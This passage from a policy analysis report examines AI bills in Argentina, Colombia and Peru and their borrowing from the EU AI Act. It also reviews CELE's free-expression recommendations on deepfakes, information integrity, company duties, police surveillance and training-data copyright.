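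### Argentina

Members of Argentina's Congress filed nine bills to regulate or promote AI in 2023 and 2024, according to DataGénero (2025), an Argentine organisation that studies data and gender. The bill that the Future of Privacy Forum examined bans systems of "unacceptable" risk and requires an assessment for bias, discrimination and other risks before a system goes on the market. It also requires every public or private body that develops or uses AI, whatever the risk, to join a national register and describe the system's purpose, algorithmic structure and security.

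This register goes well beyond the EU's, which is mainly for high-risk systems. A two-person news site that used AI to transcribe interviews would apparently have to register the tool. This requirement would be hard to defend as necessary by CELE's criteria, because it would burden small publishers and the state would gain little from knowing how they transcribe. A register limited to high-risk uses would do less harm to the press.

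CELE's own criticism concerns two Ministry of Security resolutions, which did not go through Congress. Resolution 428/2024 authorised federal police and security forces to carry out "preventive tasks" online. Resolution 710/2024, issued that July, created an AI unit to patrol social media, apply facial recognition to live camera footage, predict future crimes from past data and watch for threats or disturbances.

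CELE says the resolutions grant broad powers without adequate human rights assessments. People who expect the police to read their posts may avoid discussing a protest, even if no one removes their posts. CELE also asks how police use the information they collect, since it could enable illegal profiling.

A database of bills does not record these powers, and an AI law would limit them only if it covered the police. Argentina's proposed register would cover public bodies, so the new unit might have to disclose its systems unless Congress exempted it.

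### Colombia

CELE examined seven Colombian bills that aimed to regulate AI comprehensively, with goals ranging from promoting transparency to preventing risk. It found so many problems that it thought the drafting had been rushed. Colombia's Congress later archived several AI bills, so CELE's criticism is more useful for understanding how legislators were working than for judging what the country is likely to enact.

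The government's bill of May 2025 is more developed. It sets four risk levels, requires fundamental rights impact assessments and creates a register of high-risk systems. The science ministry would be the lead authority, and the existing trade regulator would enforce AI duties, particularly on personal data.

The bill deals with free expression more directly than the other texts in the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison. It counts a system as high-risk if it may significantly affect fundamental rights, and names privacy, freedom of expression and access to public information. By CELE's criteria this improves on laws that ignore speech, but the bill also lists recommendation engines and tools that generate synthetic content as examples of limited risk. A social network's recommendation system affects what millions of people read, so it could fit either category. The network could not know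 in advance whether it only had to inform users or had to meet a full set of high-risk duties.

The bill also includes users in its definition of "AI operators". If legislators keep this wording, they should make clear that someone who uses an image generator to mock a minister does not take on the duties of a company.

CELE has looked at policing in Colombia, as it has in Argentina. In 2021 Colombia's national police bought an AI-based "cyberintelligence" system from a company whose earlier product the army had used to spy illegally on journalists, human rights defenders and politicians. The police reported more than 21,000 hours of AI-assisted online patrols during that year's protests. CELE says online monitoring in Colombia has not strictly met the legality requirement and has led to prosecutions for legitimate expression.

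### Peru

Law 31814, from 2023, is short. It sets out principles, including one that security safeguards should be proportionate to a system's risk, and leaves the detail to a regulation, which the government adopted in 2025. A draft of that regulation listed uses that would automatically be high-risk, such as biometric identification, critical infrastructure, school admissions, hiring, credit scoring and help for judges. The list also included police tools that profile suspects, detect emotions or check evidence.

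Nearly all of these uses also appear in Annex III of the AI Act or in the European Commission's original proposal for it. So many matches, down to individual police tools, are strong evidence that the drafters worked from a European text.

CELE appears not to have published a detailed analysis of the law or the regulation. Under its criteria, the executive's role would be open to question, because Congress approved general principles and the executive decided which uses should carry the heaviest duties. This matters less for credit scoring than it would for online speech, where the legality requirement applies.

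### What the bills took from Europe

All six texts in the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison take a risk-based approach, and the think tank sees at least some influence from the EU's AI Act. The Peruvian list and the Chilean wording are better evidence of borrowing than the use of risk levels alone. Brazil's biometric exceptions also resemble Europe's, though the one for criminal investigation sounds broader than the EU's exception for suspects in certain serious crimes.

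The bills also differ from the AI Act in important ways. Brazil adds rights that apply at every level of risk, a section on copyright and a ban on autonomous weapons, which the AI Act doesn't address because it excludes military systems. Argentina would register all AI systems. Mexico's bill has a chapter of "digital rights", including a right to communicate through AI systems, but no specific means of enforcing them. It also seems to reserve high-risk systems for security agencies and the armed forces, institutions whose use of AI worries CELE in Argentina and Colombia.

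The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, finds that most of the bills are firmly grounded in fundamental rights, while CELE says that AI rules put human rights second. They disagree partly because they look for different things. The Forum gives weight to stated principles, and by that measure even the Mexican bill puts rights first. Judged by what a person can do after a bad decision, Brazil's bill does well and Mexico's does badly. CELE's claim is better supported on freedom of expression, which is not among the rights the Forum finds most often in the bills. Those are dignity, autonomy, data protection, privacy, non-discrimination and access to information.

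CELE's warning about private companies also needs adjusting for the region. These bills generally let a public authority decide which systems are high-risk, so the state keeps more power than it does under the EU's exemption for listed systems. This may be an advantage where the authority is independent and consults openly. But a government that controlled the authority could use that power against platforms that carry its critics, which would be a greater danger than companies' self-assessment.

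## What CELE asks legislators to do

CELE has given most of its advice on AI law in response to consultations by international bodies. In *Public Consultation on Freedom of Expression and Artificial Intelligence*, Garay, González Mama and colleagues (2025) replied to the officials who monitor free expression for the United Nations, the Organization of American States, the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. In *CELE submission to the Committee of Ministers’ public consultation*, Garay and González Mama (2025) commented on the Council of Europe's draft guidance on generative AI. The March 2026 submission went to the Inter-American rapporteur. None of these papers is a model law, so applying them to a national bill takes some inference. CELE has addressed governments more directly in *Aportación Conjunta de Organizaciones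 de la Sociedad Civil y Academia* (2025), a joint text with other groups for the states taking part in the Summit of the Americas.

### Existing law first

CELE advises legislators to find out what existing law covers, and whether they could adapt it, before they write a new rule about AI. It notes that electoral law deals with the manipulation of elections, and that laws on gender violence, honour or privacy can apply to sexual deepfakes. Most legal systems also punish fraud, impersonation and forgery. A new AI offence could leave a country with two definitions of the same crime.

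CELE also relies on technological neutrality, the principle that law should regulate conduct and its effects rather than a tool in the abstract. If a man ruins a colleague's reputation with a fake recording, the harm is the same whether he cloned her voice with software or hired an impressionist. González Mama and colleagues add that a restriction on speech should substantially reduce the harm in general, not just when someone uses AI to cause it.

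CELE doesn't apply the principle of technological neutrality strictly. It wants tight limits on one particular technology, facial recognition, and different rules for content moderation, writing aids and government analysis of people's behaviour. These positions fit the principle if it means only that novelty alone doesn't justify regulation. A tool may still need its own rule when it lets people do something that was impractical before, such as identifying everyone at a march.

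Existing law may, however, be too patchy or too slow to help victims. ARTIGO 19's *Inteligencia artificial y elecciones* (2025), a regional study of AI and elections, found mostly legal gaps and partial approaches, along with some short-term punitive responses. The punitive responses support CELE's warning about hasty laws, but the gaps suggest CELE may be too confident in existing law.

Legislators can deal with slowness by changing the procedure instead of the offence. Marval's *New Bill Against Deepfakes in Argentina* describes a proposal that would let people file a request online without paying court tax. A court would have to rule within 24 hours, even on a non-business day, and could order a platform to block the material until the final judgment. This procedure is fast and leaves the decision to a judge, but the bill would also temporarily suspend a platform that disobeyed the court,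 silencing all its users for the company's conduct. The bill's daily fines would be easier to defend as necessary.

### Deepfake bans and the Take It Down Act

CELE opposes strict bans on deepfakes because they can remove satire, art and criticism along with harmful material, and because an authoritarian government could use a campaign against "falsehoods" to pursue its opponents. Bans could also stop people from using synthetic video to protect themselves when they speak out. Garay and colleagues cite Operación Retuit, a Venezuelan YouTube channel where two AI-generated presenters, "La Chama" and "El Pana", read the news so that the journalists behind it could stay anonymous.

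Garay and González Mama also argued in August 2025 that no conclusive study had shown that deepfakes manipulate public debate. This is a reason to be cautious about banning deepfakes in elections, but it doesn't apply to sexual deepfakes, which harm the person shown whether or not they influence voters.

The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, covers sexual images published without consent, including deepfakes. Platforms must remove reported content within 48 hours and make "reasonable efforts" to delete known copies. González Mama and colleagues accept that the problem is real and affects women in particular. They object that the Act defines reportable content too broadly and has no effective safeguards against abuse, so false reports could lead platforms to remove satire, journalism and political comment.

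A satirical video with no sexual content falls outside the Act's purpose, but platforms may remove it without checking. A company has little reason to examine each report closely when the deadline is short and leaving material up carries a legal risk. This was a prediction, since González Mama and colleagues published their criticism only a month after the Act became law.

US copyright law, which also lets private parties demand removals, provides some evidence for this. CELE says people have exploited it to censor others. Garay and colleagues say there are documented cases of US police officers playing copyrighted music on patrol so that platforms would be more likely to take down videos of them.

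But a woman whose fake nude is circulating needs it removed within hours, and a 48-hour rule may serve her better than any lawsuit. In its advice on content moderation, CELE says platforms should explain their decisions, offer effective appeals and have a person review removals where necessary. These safeguards could reduce abuse of the rule while keeping removals fast. A law could also penalise people who knowingly file false reports.

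Latin American legislators are considering similar deadlines. CELE's *Informe legislativo 17 Argentina* examines a bill that would make intermediaries liable if they had "effective knowledge" of unlawful content and failed to act within 72 hours. The meaning of "effective knowledge" matters more than the extra day the bill gives platforms compared with the US Act. If a user's complaint is enough, platforms have the same incentive to delete content as they do under that Act, but if only a court order counts, a judge decides what is unlawful.

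### One clause applied to two videos

A hypothetical clause shows how CELE's advice might change a bill:

> No one may make or publish an AI-made video of an identifiable person without that person's consent.

The clause bans both a satirical clip of a president selling the national palace and a sexual deepfake of a private person.

The first part of the three-part test is legality. The clause is fairly clear about these two videos but vague about borderline cases. For example, "AI-made" might include a genuine recording that an editor sharpened with AI. The clause passes the legitimate-aim part for both videos, because the state may protect the rights and reputations of both presidents and private citizens.

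The two cases differ on necessity and proportionality. The consent rule would let the president veto satire, although a label would prevent any real confusion and the president could still sue over a damaging false claim. The public would lose political criticism, which human rights law protects strongly, so the ban isn't justified. A label would do almost nothing for the victim of the sexual deepfake, because the humiliation doesn't depend on viewers believing the video is real. A milder measure would probably not protect the victim, and banning publication would do little harm to public debate, so the ban is justified in that case, but the clause is still too broad.

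A narrower version could read:

> A person commits an offence by publishing a realistic image or video, made with any tool, of an identifiable person naked or in a sexual act, knowing that the person shown did not consent to its publication. This does not apply to publication necessary to report on a matter of public interest.

The satirical clip is now legal, and the victim of the sexual deepfake is protected even if the offender used ordinary editing software. The word "realistic" excludes cartoons. Labelling an image "made with AI" is not a defence. The knowledge requirement protects someone who shares an image honestly believing that the person shown agreed to it.

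Because the new wording is technologically neutral, it also covers genuine photographs, including those that document the sexual abuse of prisoners, so it needs the public-interest exception. It would still ban a realistic sexual parody of the president. Legislators could reasonably accept that, since a satirist has many other ways to make the point, but some courts might disagree.

If a country already punishes the publication of real intimate images without consent, its legislators may only need to extend that offence to synthetic images. Fraud law can cover a deepfake of a president promoting an investment scam. A fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn may need a separate electoral rule if existing law doesn't cover it.

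Chile's 2025 bill would create an exclusive right to "digital integrity" and regulate unauthorised deepfakes, according to Diez Ringele (2026). An exclusive right to one's digital image works much like a rule requiring consent, so its effect on political satire would also depend on the exceptions.

### "Information integrity"

CELE rejects "information integrity" as a legal category because it invites the state to judge whether speech is true or good enough. This is especially dangerous where courts and regulators are too weak to resist a government that wants to silence its critics. Legislators can avoid the problem by naming the conduct they want to prevent, such as knowingly publishing false voting dates.

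Garay and González Mama also argue that "disinformation" implies an intent to mislead, which an AI system that invents a source doesn't have, and that the right to free expression covers mistaken ideas too. They recommend teaching people how often these systems make errors and what the systems can't do. That would help a careful user, but education alone is a weak remedy when someone acts on false medical advice.

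Legislators will still see the term in official texts. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, revised its AI principles in 2024 after a review called for them to address information integrity. In October 2025, officials from the UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR, advised by Garay and colleagues, adopted the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. It calls for AI that supports public trust in the "reliability and integrity of the information order". The phrase does little harm as a policy goal, but CELE's warning matters most if legislators use the phrase to define an offence or a duty to remove content.

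### Duties on companies

CELE wants legislators to weigh risks openly instead of leaving that to companies. González Mama and colleagues warn that without an open process, labelling a risk "acceptable" can protect people too little in some cases and restrict them too much in others. They also want specific human rights duties that apply from an AI system's design through its use.

Garay and colleagues describe some of what these duties would involve. Companies that develop, sell or deploy AI would have to assess its effects on human rights periodically and publish the results. If they found a problem, they would have to choose the remedy that restricts rights least. For example, a platform whose moderation system made mistakes could let users appeal the removal of lawful posts and report illegal posts that the system had missed. CELE also says AI should never make the final decision where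 legal liability or ethical judgement is involved.

These duties partly answer the objection that a rights-based law acts too late. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software filtered out her application, let alone prove discrimination. An assessment before deployment could reveal the bias earlier, and published results would give her lawyer some evidence.

But they also bring CELE close to the model it criticises, because the company would again find the problem and choose the remedy. Garay and González Mama ask that measures to reduce risk also pass the three-part test, and they criticise the Council of Europe's draft for not making clear who would check this. CELE calls for independent oversight but largely leaves open who would do the checking. A legislature would have to name the body and give it the power to reject a company's remedy.

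Companies may also object that case-by-case tests give them less certainty than a list of high-risk uses. They have a point, since a firm can check a list before it invests in a product. But Garay and colleagues prefer specific rules for each use of AI to one general law, and a specific rule can be just as predictable as a list. For instance, a rule requiring human review of every automated refusal of a school place leaves little doubt about what a school must do. Legislators would apply the three-part test when writing the rule, and the school would only have to follow it. Companies would face uncertainty again if the law only told them to choose "the least restrictive measure".

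CELE recommends involving civil society, universities and technical experts in both drafting and oversight because, in its experience, few people in policy debates understand the technology or could audit it. Legislators do need this expertise, though CELE would itself benefit if they followed the advice. They should also hear from small firms and victims, whose interests may differ from those of free-expression groups.

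### State surveillance

CELE asks governments to assess surveillance technology before, during and after its use. Garay and colleagues say that authorities in Buenos Aires introduced facial recognition to find fugitives and then used it to watch political opponents. They cite the case as an example of surveillance that discourages free expression, but it also suggests why one assessment may not be enough. The original purpose could have passed an assessment at the time of purchase. Checks during use might have revealed the new purpose, and a later review could establish what happened to the data.

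The accuracy of facial recognition also needs checking under real conditions. If a system wrongly flags one face in a thousand, scanning 500,000 people will produce about 500 false matches. Operators can lower the similarity threshold to get more matches, but this also produces more errors. CELE has seen no government practice in the region aimed at measuring how facial recognition affects human rights.

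CELE asks states to go beyond assessments and ban or strictly limit AI surveillance that could unduly restrict privacy, expression and assembly, especially at protests. Even a perfectly accurate system could deter people from attending, because they would know the police could identify them.

Police forces often keep such systems secret on public-order grounds. A law could let them withhold operational details, such as the names on a watch list, but require them to publish basic facts, such as which system they bought, its legal basis and its error rate. Publishing these facts would rarely help a suspect escape. The requirement would cover units such as the one Argentina's security ministry created by resolution in 2024, unless legislators gave the police a blanket exemption.

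### Training data

CELE opposes requiring AI developers to buy licences for all the copyrighted work they use in training. It argues that large companies can pay, but local firms, universities and research centres often cannot. If only a few companies could afford to train AI, users would have fewer systems to choose from and would probably get a narrower range of answers. Garay and González Mama add that nobody owns a style, and that courts should decide case by case whether an AI output copies a protected work.

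Authors reply that companies profit from their work without asking or paying. CELE's own evidence partly supports this argument. Garay and colleagues warn that AI summaries in search engines reduce visits to news sites, which lose income and may close, making the media less varied. They suggest other ways to finance journalism and links to original sources, but neither proposal guarantees payment to the writers whose work trained a system.

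The UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR officials say in their declaration that data protection, copyright and similar rules should base the extraction of training data on consent and compensation, among other things. This is their clearest disagreement with CELE.

CELE may also overestimate how much free training data would help small developers. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes data from users, such as their past requests, as crucial for improving AI products. Large companies already have far more of this data, and a copyright exception would not change that. The exception would also let large companies use the same books and articles for free.

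A narrower exception for research and small developers, with large companies paying, would address more of both sides' concerns, but legislators would have to stop large companies from getting the data through smaller partners. CELE's proposal for "digital public goods", such as government-supported open datasets and AI systems, avoids much of the dispute, but someone has to pay to maintain them.

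### The response so far

No legislature is known to have adopted CELE's recommendations, and the Inter-American rapporteur does not appear to have published a report from the 2026 consultation. The best evidence of a response is the October 2025 declaration, which the rapporteur also signed. It applies the three-part test to restrictions on AI and protects satire and political comment. It also calls for states to require human rights checks at every stage of a system's life, and for civil society and academia to take part in making AI policy.

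CELE had asked for all of this or something close to it, but others may have too. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights organisation, answered the same consultation with *Artificial Intelligence and Freedom of Expression* (2025), and the three-part test had long been established law. The overlap shows that CELE's advice is close to the rapporteurs' views, but not that it changed them. CELE's influence will also be hard to establish in any report from the 2026 consultation, to which Derechos Digitales contributed its *Cuestionario de consulta sobre el impacto de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026).

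The Council of Europe kept some of the language that CELE had criticised. Garay and González Mama objected to describing AI as sycophantic, because a system that mirrors its users has no motive to flatter them. They also wanted a clearer distinction between expression, which states may limit, and the right to hold opinions, which is absolute. The final text of December 2025 still uses "sycophancy" and still warns that AI echo chambers could impair the right to hold opinions. It doesn't cover copyright, so it doesn't settle the dispute over training data. It recognises that badly designed filters in AI tools can amount to censorship, which is close to CELE's concern about measures that reduce risk.
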